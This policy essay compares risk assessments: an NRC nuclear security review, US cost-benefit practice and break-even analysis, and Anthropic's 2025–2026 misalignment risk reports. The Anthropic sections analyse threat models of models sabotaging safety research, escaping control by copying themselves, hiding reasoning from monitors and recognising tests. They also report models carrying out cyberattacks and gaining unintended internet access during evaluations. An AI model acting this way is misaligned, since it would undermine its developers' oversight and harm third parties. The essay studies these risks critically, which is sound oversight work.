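After losing in the Ninth Circuit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to assess the likelihood and consequences of an attack at Diablo Canyon. The staff published a draft in May 2007, took public comments, and issued the final version in August as the *Supplement to the Environmental Assessment and Final Finding of No Significant Impact* (2007).

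The staff assessed likelihood only in words. They wrote that the probability of an attack causing a significant release of radiation was "very low", and that they could not reliably quantify the probability of an attack because of "the uncertainty inherent" in assessing it. That explanation is boilerplate and mentions no attempt at an estimate. The staff's better argument, elsewhere in the document, was that the NRC had set its security requirements without regard to the probability of an attack. Leaving out a number mattered less if it would not have changed the requirements.

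The reasons for the rating were much more specific, and an outside engineer could check several of them. There had been no known attack on a site of this kind in 20 years. Each cask had 30 inches of concrete between steel shells, weighed up to 170 tons when full, and could withstand a car thrown by a tornado at 126 miles per hour. The fuel was in solid ceramic pellets, so most of it would stay near the site even if attackers broke a cask open.

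The staff did quantify the consequences. They began with attacks that intelligence and law enforcement information suggested were plausible, including a large aircraft impact and a ground assault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Pacific Gas and Electric Co* (2008), the order that upheld the assessment, describes the calculation. A staff expert modelled how the wind would carry radioactive material to the nearest home, about 1.5 miles away, and assumed that the resident stayed there for four days. Even in the worst plausible case, the resident's total dose over the next 50 years came to less than 5 rem. Five rem is the yearly limit for nuclear workers and about 50 times the dose that people near the site receive each year from the ground and from space.

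The result gives a figure for severity but none for probability, like the comply-or-explain entry for the hypothetical attack on a water utility. It is more informative than the word "small" in the 1996 study.

### What the critics could not see

A dose estimate depends heavily on how much radioactive material escapes. The NRC kept that figure secret, along with the details of the attacks it had considered, so readers could check the wind model but not its most important input.

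Mothers for Peace believed that the NRC had left out the worst plausible attack, one that starts a fire inside a canister, burns the fuel and its zirconium alloy casing, and spreads contamination widely. The group inferred this from the low dose estimate. To check, it asked for a closed hearing where it could see the secret material under a protective order. The NRC refused, arguing that even with such an order, the danger of disclosure outweighed any benefit.

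The case returned to the same three judges who had ruled against the NRC in 2006. In the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), they ruled for the agency. They held that no law required a closed hearing, so the NRC could refuse one even if the group's lawyer and expert had the right security clearances. The judges doubted the NRC's claim that a hearing on other attack scenarios would be impracticable, but accepted its security reasons. On the fire, they considered it sufficient that the NRC's staff had assured the commissioners that the staff knew about such scenarios and that these did not change the conclusion.

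That assurance leaves unclear whether the staff modelled the fire and found that little material would escape, or judged the attack implausible and never modelled it. An engineer could challenge the first conclusion and an expert on terrorism the second, but only if they knew which one the staff had reached.

### Whether it changed anything

The forced assessment does not seem to have changed any decision. Before the court's ruling, the NRC had already ordered extra security at existing storage sites in October 2002 and at Diablo Canyon in May 2005, including more patrols, more heavily armed guards and stricter screening of staff. The 2007 assessment concluded that the site needed nothing further. By then, PG&E had held its licence since 2004 and had begun building.

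The NRC had reviewed security thoroughly after the attacks of September 2001, so a careful later assessment might have found nothing left to fix. But a careless assessment would have reached the same conclusion, and the public had no good way to tell which kind the NRC had done. The lawsuit clearly did get the NRC to publish an account of its reasoning, which critics could challenge in part.

AI developers will often have equally good grounds for secrecy. A full account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might help someone make one, so some redactions in AI companies' reports are unavoidable. Lawmakers who require companies to assess every risk therefore have to decide in advance who can read the unredacted version, since the 2011 ruling suggests that courts will not grant access later. The EU's AI Office already receives nearly complete reports. Elsewhere, lawmakers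 could give a few independent specialists access to the full assessment and let them publish their conclusions, including whether the company modelled the scenarios its critics fear most.

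## Unquantified benefits in US cost-benefit analysis

Since 2003, US regulators have had guidance that works much like the two-part rule. When they issue a major regulation, they should quantify its costs and benefits, or describe in words any effect they can't quantify and explain why they can't. Agencies usually give a reason, but it is often generic, and unquantified effects tend to drop out of the totals. The guidance also recommends break-even analysis, a way to judge a safeguard without first estimating how likely the harm is.

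### Circular A-4

Presidents of both parties have required cost-benefit analysis of major regulations since 1981. Under the order now in force, which President Clinton signed in 1993, an agency may regulate only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4.

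Under the 2003 edition, an agency that cannot quantify an effect should describe it, present any figures it has, and give "the key reason(s)" why it cannot quantify the rest. It should list all unquantified effects in a table and highlight the most important. If they influence its choice of policy, it should clearly explain how. OMB warned that when important effects cannot be expressed in money, a calculation of net benefits "can even be misleading".

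Circular A-4 is closer to the second half of the two-part rule than anything in the environmental regulations, which never required agencies to explain a missing probability. But the circular calls for a written account mainly where a number is missing, while the two-part rule would require one for every risk.

The Biden administration published a revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. In the draft, OMB had cautioned that relying on "a materially incomplete monetized" analysis could mislead. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), OMB dropped that statement from the final version but kept a milder warning that such an analysis might summarise net benefits inadequately. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in early 2025, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and reinstated the 2003 text, which appears to be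 still in force.

The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extended the review process to historically independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports that two analysts at the Tax Law Center argue that cost-benefit analysis gives little useful guidance on tax and benefit rules.

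OMB can return a regulation to the agency if the analysis is inadequate. It can also waive the requirement, and private parties cannot sue to enforce a presidential order. The main judge of an agency's explanation is therefore OMB, which answers to the same president as most of the agencies it reviews.

### What the Environmental Protection Agency left out

In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (2019), Temple University law professor Amy Sinden checked how often unquantified benefits were large enough to matter. Sinden examined the analyses behind 45 major regulations that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between October 2002 and September 2015. The sample excluded joint rules with other agencies and rules that loosened existing requirements. Sinden chose the EPA because people often treat its analyses as the best in government.

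Sinden relied on the EPA's own descriptions to judge the size of benefits that had no number. In 36 of the 45 analyses, the agency had left out benefits that it called "important", "significant" or "substantial", or words to that effect, though in nine of these it hedged with a word such as "potentially". None of the 45 gave a complete total. A weakness of this method is that an agency defending a regulation has a motive to call the missing benefits important. But many of the omissions were plainly large. Fifteen of the regulations were aimed at toxic air pollutants such as benzene and arsenic, and for 13 of them the EPA put no monetary value on reducing those pollutants.

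Ten of those 13 still showed monetary benefits, because equipment that captures toxic chemicals also captures fine particles. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explains that particles are easy to monitor and cause illness fairly soon after exposure, while a study of cancer has to follow people for decades. So the EPA justified regulations against toxic chemicals mostly with the benefits of removing fine particles. An AI company could similarly measure how much a safeguard against catastrophic cyberattacks reduces ordinary fraud, which leaves records, and present that reduction as the safeguard's value.

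Only 13 of the 45 EPA analyses added "+B" to the monetary total in their final comparison of costs and benefits, with B standing for everything the EPA had not counted. In the other 32, the final tally did not show that anything was missing.

Sinden found that the EPA gave a reason for the missing numbers in 44 of the 45 analyses, but it was often as vague as "methodology and data limitations". The most common specific reason, which appeared in more than two-thirds of the analyses, was a lack of time, money or resources. In giving this reason, the agency admitted that it had not estimated the benefit, but left open whether anyone could have.

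### The reasons agencies give

*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) found a similar pattern across the government in all 106 major regulations that federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. For 56, they gave no figure at all for costs, benefits, or both. More recently, OMB found that 36.7% of the 30 major rules it reviewed in fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

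| Reason for the missing numbers | Regulations |
|---|---|
| Missing data, modelling difficulties and similar problems | 77 |
| The effect cannot be quantified in principle | 9 |
| Other | 14 |
| None given | 10 |

Masur and Posner doubt many of the agencies' claims that they lacked the data to quantify benefits. The health department said it could not fully value clearer gluten-free labels because no study showed how much labelled food people with coeliac disease ate. It could have surveyed them, as it had surveyed consumers on related questions. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to let some immigrants stay with their American families while it processed their applications, and said it could not estimate how long they would otherwise have to wait abroad. But it ran the process and could presumably have looked up the waiting times.

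When the Labor Department strengthened protections for veterans at companies with federal contracts, it used boilerplate from a presidential order about values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify, including equity". But the benefits it described were mostly better matches between veterans and employers, which labour economists can measure.

Agencies also rarely published the partial information they had. Masur and Posner suspect that agencies avoid numbers because a regulation that fails its own cost-benefit test is embarrassing and easier to attack in court, and because any estimate invites companies to reply with their own. An AI developer would have the same motives.

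### When words count as zero

Some analysts have counted unquantified benefits as zero. The economist Robert Hahn compiled a set of 136 regulations and assigned zero benefits to dozens of them because the agencies had published no monetary value. These included a rule requiring oil tankers to have double hulls and another protecting farm workers from toxic pesticides. Hahn argued that any other figure would be arbitrary, and that a zero gives agencies an incentive to produce estimates. It may do so, but zero is also an estimate, and it is almost certainly wrong for double hulls.

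A government can exploit this tendency. In 2017 the EPA proposed to repeal a wetlands protection regulation that the previous administration had estimated would bring more benefits than costs. Sinden reports that the agency cut the estimate of benefits by 85% to 90% by reclassifying benefits it had previously quantified as unquantifiable. Costs then exceeded the remaining quantified benefits, which supported repeal, although the wetlands were worth as much as before. The two-part rule should therefore require a company that replaces a published probability with an explanation to say why the old figure is no longer usable.

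Agencies sometimes give decisive weight to benefits they describe only in words. The Justice Department required prisons to take steps against rape at an estimated cost of $468.5 million a year, without estimating how many rapes this would prevent. The Department of Agriculture imposed more than $3 billion in costs to make school meals healthier and did not estimate the value of the improvement in children's health. In both cases, however, Congress had instructed the department to write new standards. *Unquantified Benefits* (Farber, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the EPA supported a regulation with partly unquantified risks by citing Congress's policy of protecting the most vulnerable people.

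The costs of the regulations also suggest that agencies seldom make expensive decisions on qualitative arguments alone. In Masur and Posner's sample, regulations with some figures for both costs and benefits cost about $750 million on average, and those with figures only for costs averaged about $150 million. Agencies may have analysed expensive regulations more carefully, but officials' reluctance to spend large sums on unquantified benefits could also explain the gap. A safety team that wants its company to delay a profitable model because of an unquantified risk would probably meet the same reluctance.

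### How courts have treated missing numbers

In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos products in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. It held that unquantified benefits could "permissibly tip the balance in close cases" but could not outweigh a large difference between the quantified costs and benefits. Under this rule, the weight of an unquantified harm depends on how close the quantified costs and benefits are, and hardly at all on the size of the harm.

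*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) is the nearest a court has come to enforcing the second half of the two-part rule, which requires agencies to explain why they can't quantify an effect. The SEC had required public companies to include shareholders' own candidates for director in the voting materials they sent out. Business groups sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck the regulation down. Among other things, it criticized the SEC for neither adequately quantifying the costs companies would face when they opposed such candidates nor explaining why it could not. Data on the cost of ordinary contested elections were readily available. The following year, the SEC's staff adopted guidance that its rule-writers should quantify costs and benefits where they can and explain why where they can't. The ruling thus led the SEC to change its procedures, which OMB could not have made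 it do because it had no authority over the SEC at the time.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (Masur and Posner, 2017) reports that nearly all scholars who have written about these two decisions condemn them. Masur and Posner themselves think the courts were right, because the analyses were seriously defective. One reason for unease is that the missing numbers in *Business Roundtable* were costs to companies. Companies have the money and the motive to sue over such costs, while the people who would benefit from a regulation are often scattered and may not know that they would.

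Courts have occasionally rejected rules because the government ignored a benefit that was hard to quantify. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit rejected fuel economy standards for light trucks because the government had put no value on reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The government had argued that estimates varied too widely, but the court replied that the value was "certainly not zero". Masur and Posner describe such rulings as rare.

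*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) shows how a small monetary estimate can draw attention away from harms that are only described. The EPA estimated that limits on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. It discussed many harms from mercury at length but put a monetary value on only one, the lower IQ of some children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish while pregnant. That came to about $5 million. One study suggested that the benefits for heart disease might be 17 times the IQ benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA because it had refused to consider cost when deciding whether to regulate. The Court did not require the agency to put a monetary value on everything, but Justice Scalia wrote that nobody would call it rational to impose billions in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". The EPA might have been better off giving no figure for mercury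 than valuing only one small part of the harm.

### Break-even analysis

Masur and Posner would have agencies publish their best guess and revise it as evidence arrives, which would at least give reviewers something to check. But sometimes nobody can assign a meaningful probability. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, considers the usual analysis difficult or perhaps impossible in those cases. He recommends break-even analysis instead. An official works out how large the unknown quantity would have to be for the regulation to be worth its cost, then judges whether it is likely to be that large. People often have to decide without knowing the benefits, the costs, or both, as Sunstein notes in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014).

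Counter-terrorism officials use the method because they can estimate the cost of a security measure and the damage an attack would do, but not how often attackers will try. If a measure costs $50 million a year and an attack would cost $1 billion, the measure breaks even if it prevents one attack every 20 years. Sinden summarises an objection by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling that the White House has often let terrorism and transport safety rules pass on this looser standard but has rarely extended it to environmental rules.

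For a safeguard against a single catastrophe, the calculation is short. Let p be the annual probability of the catastrophe without the safeguard, r the share of that risk the safeguard removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the safeguard's annual cost. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a year. It breaks even when that equals C, so:

p = C / (r × L)

Suppose an AI company is considering a safeguard that costs $200 million a year and would halve the annual risk of a $1 trillion loss. The break-even probability is $200 million / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.04% a year, or 1 in 2,500. The safeguard is worth its cost if the company thinks the loss is more likely than that.

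If the company rejects the safeguard because of its cost, it implies that the probability is below 0.04%, even though it still has not estimated it. A reviewer can then ask why the company believes the probability is that low. A rating of "very low" would not answer the question, because it could mean a probability above or below 0.04%.

The answer depends heavily on the other inputs. The table shows the break-even probability for the same $200 million safeguard under different assumptions.

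| Loss | Safeguard removes 50% of the risk | Safeguard removes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.4% a year | 2% a year |
| $1 trillion | 0.04% a year | 0.2% a year |
| $10 trillion | 0.004% a year | 0.02% a year |

A company could therefore justify or dismiss almost any safeguard by choosing a convenient estimate of the loss. The share of risk that a safeguard removes is just as easy to get wrong. A filter that blocks half of the dangerous requests in a test may not halve the risk, since determined attackers may rephrase their requests or switch to a competitor's model.

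Sunstein suggests limiting the guesswork with comparisons. For example, if agencies value preventing a death at about $9 million, the benefit of preventing 100 cases of partial paralysis is presumably below $900 million. An official can also divide the cost into smaller units. A $200 million regulation that slightly improves 20 small lakes costs $10 million per lake, which Sunstein thinks is clearly too much. Farber replies that $10 million might be reasonable if the lakes are breeding grounds for dragonflies that control mosquitoes in a nearby city. Dividing the cost makes the question easier to think about, but answering it still requires knowledge of the lakes' ecology.

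Sometimes the comparison is inconclusive. For a 2012 regulation on oil and gas production, the EPA calculated that if one group of pollutants accounted for all the benefits, cutting it would have to be worth $2,900 a ton to cover the costs. Earlier research, from cities with different conditions, put the value between $280 and $7,000 a ton. The EPA concluded that there was "a reasonable chance" that the benefits exceeded the costs. Sunstein concedes that without good comparisons the result may be little more than "a hunch", but thinks the analysis still helps because it identifies the missing information.

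Agencies could have used break-even analysis more often. In 15 cases in Sinden's sample, the EPA's monetary benefits fell short of costs or might have. The EPA had described the missing benefits as important in eight of those cases, but it did a break-even analysis for only three of the eight.

Even a sound break-even analysis only compares one safeguard with doing nothing. It does not identify the best safeguard, because a stronger one might prevent far more harm for a little more money. It also cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. If the true probability of the trillion-dollar catastrophe were 1% a year, the $200 million safeguard would pass easily, because that probability is 25 times the break-even level. But even with the safeguard, the company would be running a 0.5% annual risk, an expected loss of $5 billion a year that would fall mostly on other people.

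## Anthropic's risk reports on misalignment

Anthropic has published several long arguments about whether its models could act against the company's wishes and so contribute to a catastrophe. These provide much of what the first half of the two-part rule requires, a reasoned account in words. The August 2026 report also contains a formula for the total risk, but Anthropic filled it in with words such as "low", and two reasonable readings of those words can give totals that differ by a factor of 60.

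### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. The operator starts with a main claim, such as "this platform is acceptably safe to run in the North Sea", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a calculation or an inspection. The operator also states its assumptions, such as the highest wave the platform will meet. Unlike a bare list of test results, a safety case shows how the evidence supports the conclusion, so a critic can challenge one claim and trace what else depends on it.

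In 2025 Anthropic's policy committed it to writing something similar, an "affirmative case", once its models became capable enough. The company would have to identify the most relevant risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe a practice run at such a case. They knew of no other frontier developer that had published one.

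Anthropic called the result a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that it had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. It claimed only to describe the risk at the time. That is candid, but it leaves out the last step of a safety case, comparing the risk with a limit. It also makes vague ratings easier to accept, since "very low" never has to be precise enough to show whether the risk is below a limit.

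### From "very low" to "low"

The pilot report came out in October 2025 and mostly concerned Claude Opus 4, then several months old. It assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". For each way the harm could come about, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, evidence about its goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and factors specific to that route. This division was useful because reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds when a stronger model arrives.

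According to Bowman and colleagues, drafting the pilot and having it reviewed also led them to revise their list of threats substantially and supported changes to Anthropic's training, including some meant to keep the models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor. This is the sort of evidence needed for the rigour test, although it comes from the company itself and no regulator had required the exercise.

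Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, made risk reporting routine. It was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and covered all of Anthropic's models, including those used only internally, and their safeguards. For each risk, Anthropic committed to addressing both how much its own models add to the danger from other developers and how high the danger would be if every developer behaved as it did. It rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, "very low but not negligible".

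Anthropic did put a rough number on severity. It prioritized types of sabotage that could increase the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. This increase is relative, so a 2% chance would become at least 3%.

Anthropic described two situations to explain how it judges the likelihood of serious sabotage. It would consider sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed their output closely, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. An outsider can compare Anthropic's current practices with these descriptions without needing a number. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reports that by August, staff were heavily using an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and automate other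 engineering work. This is at least a step towards the riskier situation.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, was a separate update on a model called Mythos Preview. In its next full report, a 186-page document published on 14 August, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

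The size of this change is hard to judge because the two ratings describe somewhat different risks. The February definition of sabotage included harm that a model caused "inadvertently". The August definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the document. But the August definition also covers significantly harmful outcomes, while February's covered catastrophic ones.

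Anthropic had also used the words loosely. In February it rated sabotage "very low but not negligible" in a summary table, but wrote directly below it that risks were "low" for each threat it prioritised. Most press coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### The August formula

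The August argument concerns two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic considers eight pathways to harm, the same eight as in February, which fall into pairs:

- A model could undermine safety research, either by holding back effort in general or by targeting particular projects.
- It could help future misaligned models, through code or through their training data.
- It could escape the company's control, by copying itself elsewhere or by running unauthorised inside the company.
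- It could interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent, and divides it into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from misalignment that somebody planted deliberately

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August devotes most of its argument to the eight pathways. It splits that part again, by the kind of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it likely exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

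risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

The table shows how Anthropic fills in the formula.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | What safeguards would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen examples | Low | Harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Not rated | Harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
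| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm together) | | Harm is "likely to be mitigated" |

Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use unless someone can measure the parts. It is a little more useful than that, because Anthropic had to state a view on nearly every part. Readers can see that the case against pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on the words "very unlikely", since Anthropic does not rate the harm and is only mildly confident in its safeguards.

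The formula also exposes a slip that prose might have hidden. Anthropic concluded that the risk through the eight pathways was "very low", then raised this to "low" because its uncertainty had grown. But it also rated the risk from planted misalignment "low". A sum cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the total was at least "low" before any allowance for uncertainty, as Mowshowitz noticed. If Anthropic had used numbers, its staff would have found the slip by adding them up.

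### What "low" could mean

In its section of definitions, Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model. The computation need not be observable. This alone makes a probability hard to estimate, because nobody can simply count cases.

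The definitions that Mowshowitz goes through separate kinds of misalignment, such as coherent from incoherent, natural from engineered, and known from unknown, but none gives a probability for "low" or "very unlikely". Misalignment counts as known if it "likely exists", so even the boundary between the rows of the table depends on a probability word. Anthropic also lists four limitations of its assessment, but they all concern what the models might be like, and the lack of numbers is not among them.

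Anthropic explains why its risk reports avoid the term "safety case" and assess the whole company, but not why they express the level of risk in words. Under the second half of the two-part rule, Anthropic would have to add that explanation or give an estimate.

The difference matters because multiplication magnifies it. Suppose someone rates the probability, the harm and the unprevented share each "low". The product is one in a thousand if "low" means 10% and one in a million if it means 1%, so a tenfold difference in the meaning of "low" becomes a thousandfold difference in the product.

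The effect on Anthropic's whole argument is smaller, because some of its ratings are not low, but it is still large. The next table applies two invented readings of the ratings to the formula. It expresses harm as a share of one global catastrophe and counts the harm that Anthropic left unrated as 100%. In the loose reading, "low" means 10%, "very unlikely" means 1%, "likely to be mitigated" means that 10% of the harm remains, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that 40% remains. In the strict reading, these values are 1%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

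| Kind of misalignment | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 10% × 10% = 1% | 100% × 1% × 1% = 0.01% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% × 100% × 40% = 0.4% | 0.1% × 100% × 20% = 0.02% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% × 10% = 1% | 1% × 1% = 0.01% |
| Total | 2.4% | 0.04% |

The totals correspond to about a 1 in 42 chance of a full catastrophe under the loose reading and 1 in 2,500 under the strict reading. Most people would want a company to behave very differently in those two cases. The invented safeguard from the discussion of break-even analysis costs $200 million a year and halves the annual risk of a $1 trillion loss. If these totals are annual, the safeguard prevents $12 billion of expected loss a year under the loose reading, 60 times its cost, but only breaks even under the strict reading.

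The choice of reading also changes how the risks rank. A safety team using the loose reading would work on known and context-dependent misalignment first, while a team using the strict reading would consider pervasive misalignment as large a risk as the other two combined. Two groups in the same company could therefore draw up conflicting plans from the same report.

Anthropic could probably have replaced some of the words with numbers. The report's appendix on monitoring of internal use includes evaluations of the automated monitors, which give some evidence of how much harm the safeguards would catch. Those results would not establish the share caught in a real catastrophe, but Anthropic could have given a range for that factor and explained why it had none for the others.

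### The claim about covert capabilities

Much of the August argument depends on Claim 1, which does not appear in the formula. The claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control it. The main evidence is that the models did badly in tests of hidden reasoning and of concealing their actions.

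Several later claims rely on the inference that severe misalignment is unlikely because staff would have seen signs of it and have not. This inference is sound only if the models could not have hidden the signs, which is what Claim 1 asserts. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models indicates that such misalignment is "unlikely", as does the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how a model behaves. Experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave indicate that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of the training process.

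Whether these four lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and an "unlikely" line of evidence alone would lower the probability to 20% and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If the four are independent, they lower it to about 1.8%. But a model that could hide its aims might produce the same reassuring result in all four. In that case the extra lines add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 20%.

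The factors in the formula are linked in the same way. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to contain pervasive misalignment, because if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and is probably not containing it either. The formula can account for this if the company estimates each factor assuming that the earlier ones have gone badly, but people who rate the factors separately can easily forget to make that assumption.

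An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, all three factors are 10%, for a product of 0.1%. If it is false, all three rise to 50%, for a product of 12.5%. With a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, the expected risk is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 12.5% ≈ 0.72%

This is about seven times the risk that a reader would calculate by assuming Claim 1 is true, and roughly 87% of it comes from the unlikely case. So Anthropic was right to raise its rating when its uncertainty grew, even if its central argument still supported "very low". A published range would have shown whether the central estimate rose or only the uncertainty around it, which a one-word rating cannot show.

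Anthropic is fairly open about what would weaken the argument. It lists four limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also became less confident in the evidence from its training experiments after the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which followed a series of failures with models at OpenAI. And it disclosed that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute. That disclosure is specific enough for readers to check in the next report whether Anthropic has reviewed the transcripts and whether the rating has changed.

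Recent events bear on the claim that staff would notice. During one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and three of these cases involved attacks on real websites. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI. This shows that the company can miss conduct even when nobody has hidden it, which weakens any argument from the absence of signs. It doesn't show that the models were hiding anything.

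Mowshowitz also disputes that the eight pathways are sufficient. Anthropic chose the list and then explained why each item was under control, so success on those eight is little evidence of safety from a danger nobody thought of. Mowshowitz would add incidental harm to the list, since much of the damage in the OpenAI case was a side effect of models pursuing something else.

Despite these objections, Mowshowitz agreed with the overall rating of "low", called the report moderately good news, and admitted he had been wrong to doubt the value of publishing such reports. The numbered claims made his criticism possible, because a reader could accept Claim 3, doubt Claim 5 and reject Claim 7 instead of having only a one-word rating to assess.

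### METR's reviews

METR, the organisation that compared companies' safety policies, has reviewed Anthropic's misalignment arguments three times. For the pilot report, it received redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An internal team at Anthropic also reviewed the pilot report. Bowman and colleagues report that both reviewers endorsed the rating but raised doubts about some of the evidence and reasoning.

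METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could be more. It recommended deeper investigation of how far models recognise tests and of disguised misaligned reasoning.

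Anthropic also disclosed that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence that the tests had not badly underestimated the model. But a company doesn't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and a few weeks of use without incident reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster.

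METR published its review of the August argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but had no separate material to check that evidence against. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

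According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. So in all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's rating while finding fault with parts of the case for it. This is not improper, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion on other grounds, as METR did in March. But "low" is such a broad term that a reviewer who privately put the risk at 3% and a company that put it at 0.03% could both call the risk "low" without learning that their estimates differed by a factor of 100.

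## Two Anthropic risk ratings tested by reviewers and later facts

In February 2026, Anthropic rated four risks, including misalignment. Problems have since emerged with two of the other three ratings. METR agreed with the "very low" rating for automated research but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that a key safeguard had been off for about 50,000 people. Requiring a number would have exposed the first problem but probably not the second.

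### A survey of 16 staff

AI models might come to do most research and development, in AI or in fields such as cyberwarfare. Progress could then become so fast that one country gains overwhelming power or people lose control of the models. Anthropic wrote in February that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in any other risk it assessed. But it rated the risk of catastrophe "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of the company's researchers.

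Anthropic's tests no longer gave this claim much support. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and reported that none of them thought better tools would let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

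METR obtained the questionnaire and examined it in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer.

Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had either been forecasting something else or become more sceptical of the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted this person as a no, telling METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different".

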